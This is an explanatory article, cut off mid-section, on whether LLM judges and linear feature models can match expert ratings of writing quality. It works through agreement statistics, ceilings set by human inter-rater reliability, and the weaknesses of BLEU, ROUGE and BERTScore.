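# Can LLM judges and linear feature models match expert ratings of writing quality?

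## Expert ratings, automated evaluators and how agreement is measured

Experts such as examiners and editors have long set the standard for writing quality. Researchers and AI companies now want far more expert judgments, because language models produce text faster than anyone can read it, and two cheaper substitutes are in wide use. The older is the linear feature model, a regression that predicts a human rating from countable features of a text, such as sentence length. The newer is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. Whether either can stand in for an expert depends partly on the question the expert answered and the statistic researchers use to compare the answers.

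Expert reading is slow and costs money. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) paid professional copy editors $35 to $45 an hour to look for slop, meaning the generic, wordy, irrelevant or otherwise formulaic low-quality text that people associate with AI. An editor took 10 to 15 minutes on a news article of about 870 words. At those rates, having three editors review each of a thousand articles would cost about $17,500 to $34,000 and take at least 500 hours of their time.

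A program can't check a short story against an answer key, as it can a maths problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the same point about open-ended questions to chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They argued that without a reference answer it is very hard to write rules for a program to apply, and that metrics such as BLEU, which count overlap with a reference answer, don't help either. They proposed using a strong language model as the judge.

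### What an expert judgment looks like

The simplest rating is a yes/no label, such as slop or not, or pass or fail. It is quick to give but doesn't record degree. A numerical score does, but each reader has to interpret the scale, so one marker's 4 out of 6 may be another's 3. The step from 2 to 3 may also differ in size from the step from 5 to 6. Statisticians call such data ordinal. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that even the mean of ordinal scores has no clear meaning, though many researchers compute it.

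Asking readers which of two texts is better avoids the need for a rating scale, but the answer doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad. Marking passages takes the most work and gives the most information, including where the problems are, which a score can't show. Shaib and colleagues had their editors read each text in full, say whether it seemed like slop to them, and then highlight the offending words and tag each highlight with a fault, such as irrelevance or repetition.

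An expert here is anyone with professional experience or training in judging writing, including copy editors, teachers, examiners and writers with a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA). These groups learn to look for different things. Examiners practise with a single mark scheme until their marks agree with their colleagues', which novelists have usually not done. The copy editors in the slop study met after a pilot round to agree on what the labels meant, so their later answers reflect that discussion as well as their professional experience. Zheng and colleagues took many of their human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where any member of the public can vote, so those votes set a different standard from expert ratings. Even experts of the same kind disagree with each other, which limits how closely any evaluator can match them.

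### How an LLM judge works

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, expresses the procedure as R = J(C₁, ..., Cₙ), where a judge model J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R, which may be a score or a ranking. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of the judge's prompt: a role for the model, instructions, the criteria and perhaps their definitions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text to be judged, and the format of the answer.

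The single-text prompt of Zheng and colleagues is typical. The model must act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. Those six criteria suit a chatbot's answer, but a researcher who wants a judgment of prose must add the cliché, rhythm and structure that an editor would also consider.

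Often the researcher supplies a rubric, a list of criteria that describes each level of performance and the points it earns. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a judge that assigns points against a rubric from one that rates free-form quality. Assigning points depends less on the judge's taste, and much school marking works this way.

To compare two texts, the researcher puts both in the prompt and the model answers A, B or tie. Comparing every pair in a set of a hundred texts takes 4,950 calls, while scoring each text once takes a hundred. A judge may also favour whichever text comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same text won both times. Doing this for a hundred texts would take 9,900 calls. Scoring texts one at a time needs fewer calls but can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when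 the researcher changes the model or even just the scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the numerical range as a part of the judge that needs separate testing.

The two procedures can also contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a text that scores 5 but does not reliably beat one that scores 4 when the judge compares them side by side. Direct comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

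A reward model, like an LLM judge, evaluates text. Developers train it to give any text a score, then use it to train a language model towards higher scores or to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts. It learns its standard from examples, typically pairs of texts in which someone has marked the better one, whereas an LLM judge follows written instructions. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each text independently and the higher score counts as the preference, so circular preferences can't arise.

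### How a linear feature model works

A linear feature model is a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + bₙxₙ

Each x is a measured property of the text, each b is the weight on that property, and b₀ is a starting value. To find these values, a researcher takes texts that experts have already rated and uses a program to fit the predictions to the experts' scores, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The researcher then judges the model by how well it predicts expert scores for texts that were not used in the fitting.

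Here is a model with three features and invented numbers, applied to one essay on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Feature | Value in this essay | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | 2.0 |
| Mean sentence length, in words | 18 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Subordinate clauses per sentence | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Predicted score | | | 3.4 |

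For a yes/no label the same kind of sum, now called z, goes through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a slop model has a starting value of −0.5 and weights of 0.05, −1.0 and −0.3 on the same three features. For this essay, z = −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.8, and the probability of slop is about 0.31. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the model labels the essay "not slop".

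Real models use more features. Shaib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to features such as the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree, the number of noun and verb phrases, and the frequency of very common words. These features overlap (long sentences tend to have deep trees), and when two features rise and fall together, it is hard to estimate how much weight each should get. So they dropped near-duplicate features and penalized large weights. They also tried compressing the features into a smaller set of uncorrelated components, then fitting the boundary that best separates slop from other text.

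Anyone can read a linear feature model's weights and see why a text got its score, but the model uses only the features someone chose to count. If the sentences of the essay above were put in random order, all three features would keep their values and the essay would still get 3.4, though no examiner would give it that score. A linear feature model is also fitted to particular experts' ratings and so scores on their scale, whereas an LLM judge normally isn't, and its 4 may represent a very different level of quality from theirs. This difference matters when comparing the two.

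### Measures for yes/no labels

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each label the same 100 texts (the numbers are again invented).

| | Judge: slop | Judge: not slop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: slop | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Expert: not slop | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the judge's "slop" labels that the expert agrees with, here 20 of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of the expert's "slop" labels that the judge also gave, here 20 of 35, or 57%. Raising one can lower the other, since a judge that labels every text slop gets perfect recall but poor precision. Both measures also work for marked passages if you count characters or words instead of whole texts.

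The expert and the judge agree on 75 texts. That sounds decent until one notices that a judge with the single answer "not slop" would agree on 65. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. In the table, pₒ is 0.75. Both raters would say "slop" by chance with probability 0.35 × 0.30 and "not slop" with probability 0.65 × 0.70, so pₑ is the sum, 0.56, and κ is 0.19 / 0.44, or 0.43. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is what the judge with one answer would get. Many authors describe κ using Landis and Koch's bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves conceded that the bands were arbitrary.

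Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose the expert labels 5 texts out of 100 as slop and the judge labels 6, with only one text labelled slop by both. They agree on 91 texts, but chance agreement (pₑ) is already about 0.90, so κ is only 0.13. Gwet's AC1, an alternative for such cases, uses the same formula but replaces pₑ with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' rates of saying "slop". For the same 100 texts, AC1 is 0.90. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses, recommends using AC1 for its stability, or at least reporting it alongside κ.

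Reporting both κ and AC1 seems right, because AC1 can make a judge look better than it is. The judge in that example missed four of the expert's five slop texts, and in the first table, a judge that always answered "not slop" would get an AC1 of 0.51. A high AC1 with a low κ usually means that the raters agree about the common label, so recall on the rare label is then the number to check. Geijer and colleagues add that the verbal labels for ranges of κ don't apply to AC1, and that κ values from different studies can be compared only broadly, because the mix of labels affects them so much.

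### Measures for scores and choices

Plain κ penalizes ratings of 4 and 5 as heavily as ratings of 1 and 6. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues against using plain κ for any ordered scale and uses a weighted version. Essay marking usually uses quadratic weighted kappa, where the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the ratings, so a three-point difference is penalized nine times as heavily as a one-point difference. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected by chance.

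Several statistics related to κ measure agreement among more than two readers. Fleiss' kappa handles unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any kind of scale and allows missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between texts with the variation between raters, and its value depends on whether the researcher requires raters to give the same scores or only to put the texts in the same order.

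Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks, so it depends only on their order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of text pairs in which the evaluator picks the text that humans preferred, and guessing gives 50%. It also depends on how researchers treat ties. If a judge gets 60 pairs right and 20 wrong and calls 20 a tie, its accuracy is 60% when ties count as errors, as in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), and 75% when ties are left out.

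AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies the same idea to yes/no labels. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive text above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. Suppose a model gives three slop texts probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being slop, and gives two clean texts 0.5 and 0.2. The slop text scores higher in five of the six pairs of slop and clean texts, so AUROC is 0.83. But with a cut-off of 0.7, the same model catches only one of the three slop texts. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, while κ, precision and recall do, so comparing one evaluator's AUROC with another's κ doesn't show which is better.

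### Ranking correctly and scoring correctly

An evaluator can rank every text correctly and still give each one the wrong score.

| Text | Expert score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 10 |

Both correlations are 1 and pairwise accuracy is 100%, but the judge never gives a text the same score as the expert. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores, is 4 points. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.20, and plain κ is slightly below zero. If the pass mark is 6, the expert passes one text and the judge passes all five. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal exam answers, reports several statistics side by side because a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can correlate highly with human scores even when its own scores are far from them.

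Conversely, an evaluator that gives all five texts a 4 has a mean absolute error of only 1.2 points but does not distinguish the best text from the worst.

How much each failure matters depends on how the scores will be used. Someone who wants the best of ten drafts needs only the order, and *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) uses rank correlation alone on the grounds that the exact score is irrelevant when only the ranking has value. A school that awards grades needs the scores themselves to be accurate. With a handful of expert ratings, a researcher can easily correct a constant error like the judge's by subtracting 4 from each score, but this kind of adjustment can't correct a wrong order.

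## How closely experts agree and what limit that sets

The more experts disagree, the less closely an evaluator can match their ratings. Two well-known lines of research on human readers seem to contradict each other about how much experts disagree.

### Readers who scatter and panels that converge

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied how educated people grade without being given a common standard. Fifty-three readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen, choosing from nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. About 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

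The spread of grades overstates the disagreement, because a few eccentric readers out of 53 can stretch the grades across the whole scale. The correlation between readers is a better measure of agreement, and it is low. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so sharing a profession didn't improve agreement.

Experts usually agree more closely under the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. They rate the creativity of a set of works without a rubric. According to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, Amabile's rules require judges to know the field, work independently, see the works in random order and compare them with each other rather than with an outside standard. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*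 that researchers don't need explicit criteria if suitable observers agree. The instructions for raters in one study included the sentence "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery."

Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, had 13 experts rate 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. The experts were writers and literary editors, teachers of creative writing, and psychologists who study creativity. Baer and colleagues measured agreement with coefficient alpha, which estimates how well the panel's average ratings would correlate with those of another panel of the same size and kind. Alpha was 0.94 for the stories, 0.96 for the narratives and 0.87 for the poems.

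Expert panels don't always agree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts in haiku and language rated haiku by undergraduates, and the intraclass correlation for their average rating was below 0.20, so the researchers dropped the ratings. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, note that researchers consider the consensual assessment technique a gold standard even though its reliability depends on which procedures they choose.

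### What averaging does

The figures seem to contradict each other mostly because they are different statistics. The 0.31 measures agreement between two readers, while the alphas measure the reliability of the average rating from 13 readers.

Suppose each rating has a part that all the experts share and a part peculiar to one expert on one text. The correlation between two experts, r, is then the share of the variance that they have in common, and statisticians call it the single-rater reliability. Averaging k experts leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

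r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.40 and five raters, it gives 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. For the readers in the 1961 study, with r = 0.31, it gives 0.82 for a panel of ten and 0.96 for all 53. The average of all 53 was about as reliable as the averages in the eighth-grade study, although any two readers disagreed badly.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how closely two raters agree from the reliability of a whole panel. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had ten published poets rate 205 very short science-fiction poems by college students. The panel's alpha was high, at 0.83, but it implies a correlation of only about 0.33 between two poets.

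For Baer and colleagues' experts, the same calculation gives about 0.55 for stories, 0.63 for narratives and 0.34 for poems. The researchers also drew three random pairs of raters for each genre and found higher averages of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. But three is a small sample of the 78 pairs that thirteen raters form, so the figures from alpha, which uses every rating, are probably safer.

On stories and narratives, those experts agreed more closely than the readers of 1961. Several things might explain this. The experts all had experience with the writing of children that age, and they rated one quality instead of general merit. The researchers also encouraged them to sort the texts into low, medium and high piles before scoring, which pushes everyone to use the scale in a similar way. Baer and colleagues attribute the agreement to the unusually wide range of creativity in a national sample.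 Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### The human ceiling on a correlation

The human ceiling is the highest agreement with a human rating that any evaluator could show, given how far humans disagree. For correlations it follows from the same picture of shared and peculiar parts. The peculiar part of an expert's rating has nothing to do with the evaluator's errors, so it adds to the variance of the ratings without adding to what the two sets of scores have in common. The result is the attenuation formula:

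observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_E × r_H)

Here r_E is the reliability of the evaluator's scores and r_H is the reliability of the human ratings. Because the true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed √(r_E × r_H), except by chance in a small sample. The table gives this limit for a perfectly consistent evaluator (r_E = 1).

| Correlation between two experts | Ceiling against one expert | Against the mean of 3 | Against the mean of 5 | Against the mean of 10 |
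|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The top row uses the median correlation from 1961. The bottom row uses the midpoint of the 0.70 to 0.80 range that Baer and colleagues say large-scale writing tests often accept. A correlation of 0.55 with a single reader would be close to perfect in the top row's setting but mediocre in the bottom row's. The same calculation applies to copy editors who look for slop, teachers and creative-writing experts, whose agreement varies a good deal.

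The formula can also show when noise doesn't explain a low correlation. Kaufman and colleagues had 106 college students rate the poems too. The students' average was very reliable, with an alpha of 0.94, mainly because there were so many of them (for ten students it would have been 0.58). The ceiling on the correlation between the students' average and the poets' was √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.88, but the actual correlation was 0.22. Dividing 0.22 by 0.88 gives a true correlation of about 0.25, so the students as a group had a different idea of a creative poem than the poets did. An LLM judge that returns the same score on every run may also correlate weakly with expert ratings, because consistency raises the ceiling without necessarily raising the correlation itself.

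Many researchers use the correlation between human raters as the benchmark for a judge, but a judge can score higher than that. If two experts correlate at 0.40, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.63 with either of them, because both experts' ratings are noisy and the judge's are not. A judge that reaches 0.45 beats the human benchmark, but its correlation would still be only 0.71 if the experts' ratings had no noise.

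*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports agreement figures for answers to questions about culture rather than for prose. Five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated the same answers as three people. On task quality, the average agreement between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 between two people. If these figures are treated as correlations, the ceiling is √0.474, or 0.69, and the judges reached about 61% of it. On two more subjective rubrics, they reached 58% and 66% of the human level, or only 35% to 40% of the ceiling. So the judges had room to improve on all three rubrics, and disagreement among the humans doesn't account for the judges' poor results on the subjective ones.

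Comparing a judge with an average can instead exaggerate the judge's advantage over individual experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 expert raters correlated with each other at just 0.158 on average, while an LLM judge correlated at 0.715 with their mean. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the mean of 16 such raters has a reliability of about 0.75, much higher than a single rater's. By the attenuation formula, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. The judge still does much better than that, though a perfect judge would have reached about 0.87.

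### The ceiling when experts choose between two texts

Suppose that for each pair of texts there is one that most experts would prefer, the consensus text, and that each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both pick it or both pick the other text:

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose each expert independently picks the consensus text with probability p. Two experts agree when both pick it or both pick the other text, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 58% of the time, p is 0.70, since 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A perfect judge always picks the consensus text, so it would match a single expert only 70% of the time.

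*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a GPT-5.5 judge and human experts would choose the same research reports from pairs written by an automated system. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each compared one pair, with five people assigned to each of the ten pairs. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time.

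The judge's 68% agreement with individual experts is nearly at the 70% ceiling, though it would look poor as a benchmark score. If the judge picks the consensus text with probability q, then 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.68, which makes q 0.95. The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on eight pairs out of ten, which is about what a perfect judge would achieve, because with p at 0.70 a majority of five experts picks the consensus text only 84% of the time.

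However, the 68% comes from only ten pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. If we treat the experts' 58% as exact, the lower end implies a judge that picks the consensus text 60% of the time, barely better than chance, and the upper end is above the ceiling. The 58% is also an estimate from the same ten pairs. The experts were comparing the merits of research, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 can judge prose.

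The value of p probably differs between pairs. Suppose all experts agree on 16% of the pairs and are evenly split on the other 84%. Two experts would still agree 58% of the time (0.16 + 0.42), but even a perfect judge would match an expert only 58% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. Human agreement of 58% therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 58% and 70%, and it is 70% only if every pair is equally hard.

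Some texts are harder to judge than others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all of them agreed on about a quarter of the turns. LLM judges did better where the people agreed more. On the unanimous turns, agreement between judge and humans was 0.93 with a two-way label but 0.63 with a rating scale. A researcher who keeps only the texts that experts agree on will therefore report higher judge accuracy than one who keeps them all, and both figures can be correct.

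### How the spread of quality changes the result

It is easier to rank texts that differ a lot. When the texts in a test are all about equally good, the same errors of judgment are larger relative to the differences in quality, and the correlation drops. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation between an evaluator's scores and quality in a varied set of texts, and u is the standard deviation of quality in a narrower set divided by that in the varied set, the correlation in the narrower set is

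r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.80 and u = 0.3, the formula gives 0.24 / 0.646, or about 0.37. It assumes that scores rise linearly with quality and that the evaluator's errors are as large in the narrow set as in the wide one. If scores also follow a bell curve, pairwise accuracy falls from about 80% to 62%, even though the evaluator is no worse.

School essays can range from barely readable to fluent, whereas ten drafts of a story by the same language model are usually all grammatical and competent. An evaluator that does well on the essays may therefore look almost useless on the drafts, even if neither the genre nor the model is at fault. In the managerial study, both the judge and the experts gave scores near the top of the scale, which also left little variation to rank.

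A narrow range of quality also lowers the correlation between experts. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.80 on the varied texts and their errors stay the same size, their ratings will correlate at only about 0.26 on the narrow set. The ceiling on a judge's correlation with one expert then falls from 0.89 to 0.51. A judge's correlation should therefore be compared with a ceiling calculated from the same set of texts. Using expert agreement from a study with a different mix of texts can make a judge look much better or worse than it is.

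### Error or taste

All these formulas treat anything specific to one expert's ratings as noise. Some of it is noise, because readers get tired, skip a paragraph, or grade more harshly after reading something excellent. But some of it is consistent preference, as when an editor who dislikes ornate prose marks it down every time.

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error and the idiosyncrasies of individual readers. In the rest, they found substantial agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. In an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) also found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, but only three weak groupings, which they conceded might be due to chance.

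One way to separate error from taste is to have people regrade the same texts after they have forgotten their first grades. Suppose two readers correlate at 0.31 with each other, and each correlates at 0.70 (an invented figure) with their own earlier grades. Then 31% of the variance in grades comes from a standard all readers share, 39% from stable personal taste, and 30% from error. A judge that has to serve all readers can use only the shared standard, so it can't correlate above √0.31, or 0.56, with any one reader. But a model trained on one reader's past grades could in principle reach √0.70, or 0.84, with that reader.

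Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to fit a model to individual experts. Nine experts in language technology and the IT industry had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave the same score as the expert between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on a few of an expert's scores improved the match for all nine, in one case from 9% to 46%. This suggests that some of the disagreement was systematic, although part of the gain may just come from learning that an expert gives a lot of 4s, which reflects how they use the scale more than what they value in a proposal.

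Lin and colleagues also edited the model directly, using information about each expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that much expert judgment is tacit. They also note that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so the stated criteria may be rationalizations. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that an LLM will judge as a particular editor does if it is given that editor's stated principles.

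Averaging expert ratings reduces error, but it can mislead when the experts differ in taste. If half the experts give an ornate story a 6 and the other half give it a 2, the mean is 4, and a judge that gives it a 4 is counted as agreeing perfectly even though no expert gave that score.

Yes/no labels can also mislead because raters sometimes have to pick one answer when they think either is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The marked answers are called a response set. An invented example shows why this can change which judge ranks highest. Suppose 60 of 100 texts are clear cases, the other 40 could reasonably get either label, and experts who have to choose label all 40 "not slop".

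| | Clear texts right | Same forced choice as experts on the other 40 | Forced-choice agreement | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 48 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 88% | 88% |
| Judge B | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 70% | 100% |

Judge A scores higher on the usual test because, like the experts, it labels doubtful cases "not slop", even though it gets 12 clear cases wrong. Judge B never gives an answer that the experts would reject. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. In the worst case, the judge that scored best on forced choices performed 31% worse than the one that scored best on response sets.

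Response sets take more of the experts' time, and most existing writing datasets don't have them. An easier step is to publish each expert's ratings separately, which fits Chehbouni and colleagues' advice to present results without aggregating them. Readers can then see whether a judge is moderately close to all the experts or very close to some and far from others, which a single average would hide.

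## Why reference-based and accuracy-based metrics miss writing quality

For two decades, many researchers evaluated machine-written texts without expert ratings. They used programs that measure how closely each text resembles a human-written model answer, called the reference. The best-known programs are BLEU (2002), ROUGE (2004) and BERTScore (2020). *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) notes that story-generation researchers relied mostly on BLEU and ROUGE. However, nobody had established that a good story resembles the reference.

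### How the metrics compute a score

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, the program finds the precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the count, so an n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it. Without clipping, a candidate that just repeated "the" would have a perfect one-word precision. The four precisions then go into a geometric mean:

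BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a candidate from getting a perfect score by copying one short phrase. It is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words.

Suppose the reference is "The old house stood silent at the end of the lane," and a dull near-copy is "The old house was there at the end of the lane." The near-copy shares 9 of its 11 words with the reference, 7 of its 10 two-word sequences, 5 of its 9 three-word sequences and 3 of its 8 four-word sequences. The sentences are the same length, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1, and BLEU is (9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 × 3/8)^(1/4), or 0.59.

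Another candidate reads "Nobody had opened the shutters on the last house in years." Most editors would probably prefer it, because it conveys the neglect through a detail. But it shares only "house" and two uses of "the" with the reference, and no pair of consecutive words. Since p₂ is zero, the whole product is zero. (Many versions of BLEU add a small constant to avoid exact zeros, but the score would still be tiny.)

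ROUGE puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The table gives recall for both, though researchers often report a combination of recall and precision.

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
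| The new house stood silent at the end of the lane. | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The old house was there at the end of the lane. | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| At the end of the lane. | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Nobody had opened the shutters on the last house in years. | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The best sentence scores lowest on all three measures, below even a fragment. A sentence that gets a fact wrong scores highest, because changing "old" to "new" removes only a few n-gram matches with the reference.

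BERTScore allows for synonyms. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program pairs each word of the candidate with the most similar word in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. If a three-word candidate has best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its precision is 0.8. Matching each reference word to the candidate in the same way gives recall, and the final score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. "Quiet" gets nearly full credit for "silent", but a writer who describes a different detail or changes the plot still loses credit for every departure from the reference.

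### Tests against human ratings

Chhun and colleagues tested 72 automatic metrics on their HANNA dataset of 1,056 stories. For each of 96 prompts, the dataset has one story from each of ten systems and one human story, which served as the reference. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

Some reference-based metrics can give nearly the same score to stories whose relevance ratings differ widely. Two machine-written stories answered a prompt about an exterminator who must fight every creature he has killed, and their average relevance ratings were 2.0 and 3.7. Both had a BLEU score of 0.01, and their BERTScores were 0.50 and 0.52. ROUGE-1 did rank the more relevant story higher, at 0.33 versus 0.24.

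When Chhun and colleagues compared stories written from the same prompt, most metrics had weak or moderate correlations with the ratings. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Most values were below 0.50, and many were below 0.30. When the researchers averaged each system's scores over all its stories and ranked the ten systems, most correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.70. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a metric may help choose between two story generators even if it is a poor guide to which of two stories is better. Anyone who wants to use a metric as a reward in training needs the correlations for stories written from the same prompt.

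Noise in the ratings accounts for part of the weakness. The reliability of the three workers' average was only 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, which limited Pearson correlations to roughly 0.53 and 0.75. The best metric for each criterion reached 0.33 and 0.59. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of 72 metrics tested on the same stories. For surprise and coherence, the best metrics were simple statistics about new words and repeated phrases rather than reference-based metrics.

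HANNA is now mainly of historical interest because current models write far better than the ten systems it tested. The best of these, GPT-2, had an average rating of 2.73, against 3.76 for the human stories. The raters were also not experts, as *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out. Chhun and colleagues paid them 28 cents for a task meant to take 90 to 120 seconds. The results therefore show that the metrics poorly matched the ratings of hurried readers, but not how well they would match those of editors.

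Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) built *LiteraryQA* by correcting an older set of questions and answers about literary works. Seven language models answered 500 of the questions, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each evaluator's ranking of the seven models matched the human ranking.

| Evaluator | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.06 |
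| ROUGE-L | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1, given the reference answers | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of the book | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, given the reference answers | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, also given a summary of the book | 0.69 |

METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. Prometheus 2 is a small open model trained to evaluate text. A τ of 0.06 means the metric put about 11 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order, which is what guessing would achieve.

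The overlap metrics failed partly because the reference answers average about four words, so a longer answer loses credit even if it is right. NExtLong-8B, a small model, came first on exact match and ROUGE-L, but Prometheus 2 ranked it last and Claude 3.5 Haiku first. The judges improved when given a summary of the book, presumably because they could then accept correct answers that the references didn't include.

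With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.98 for the best judge and from 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR, so the judge's lead is uncertain. The raters also scored short answers for their content, not their prose. The study still shows that overlap metrics can fail even when there is a right answer, and the problem is worse for stories, which don't have one.

Researchers have known about these weaknesses for years. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), BLEU and ROUGE correlated at only 0.05 to 0.12 with human ratings of the quality of short computer-generated texts. *Agents' Room* (2024), a study of story generation, acknowledges that such metrics don't effectively measure whether a story is original and well written, but still reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore alongside an LLM judge. The metrics take little compute, give the same result every time, and make it easier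 to compare new work with old.

### Where references work

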